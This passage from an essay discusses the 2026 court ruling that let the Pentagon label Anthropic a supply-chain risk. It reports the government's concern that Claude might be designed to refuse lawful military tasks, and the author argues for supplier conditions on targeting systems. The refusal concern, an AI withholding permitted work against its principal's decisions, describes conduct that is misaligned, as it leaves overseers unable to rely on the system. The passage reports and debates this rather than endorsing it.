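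Governments argue that suppliers should not set military policy. Voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's terms of service, and a commander needs to know that software will not refuse a lawful task during a battle. The appeals court accepted a version of this concern, holding that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing such tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a conservative think tank, accepts that a company may decline the government's business but objects to vendors keeping control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on.

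That distinction is reasonable, and Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But it is a better reason to find another supplier than to punish the first one. "Lawful" is also a weak limit for target lists, since no law sets a maximum error rate or a minimum time for review. To reduce the risk without choosing targets itself, a supplier could require logs, separate samples for each community and a new check after every change in the cut-off. None of the three companies is known to have asked for these measures.

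Such conditions would be more effective if competing suppliers also imposed them. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but OpenAI's model was among those that replaced Claude in Maven.
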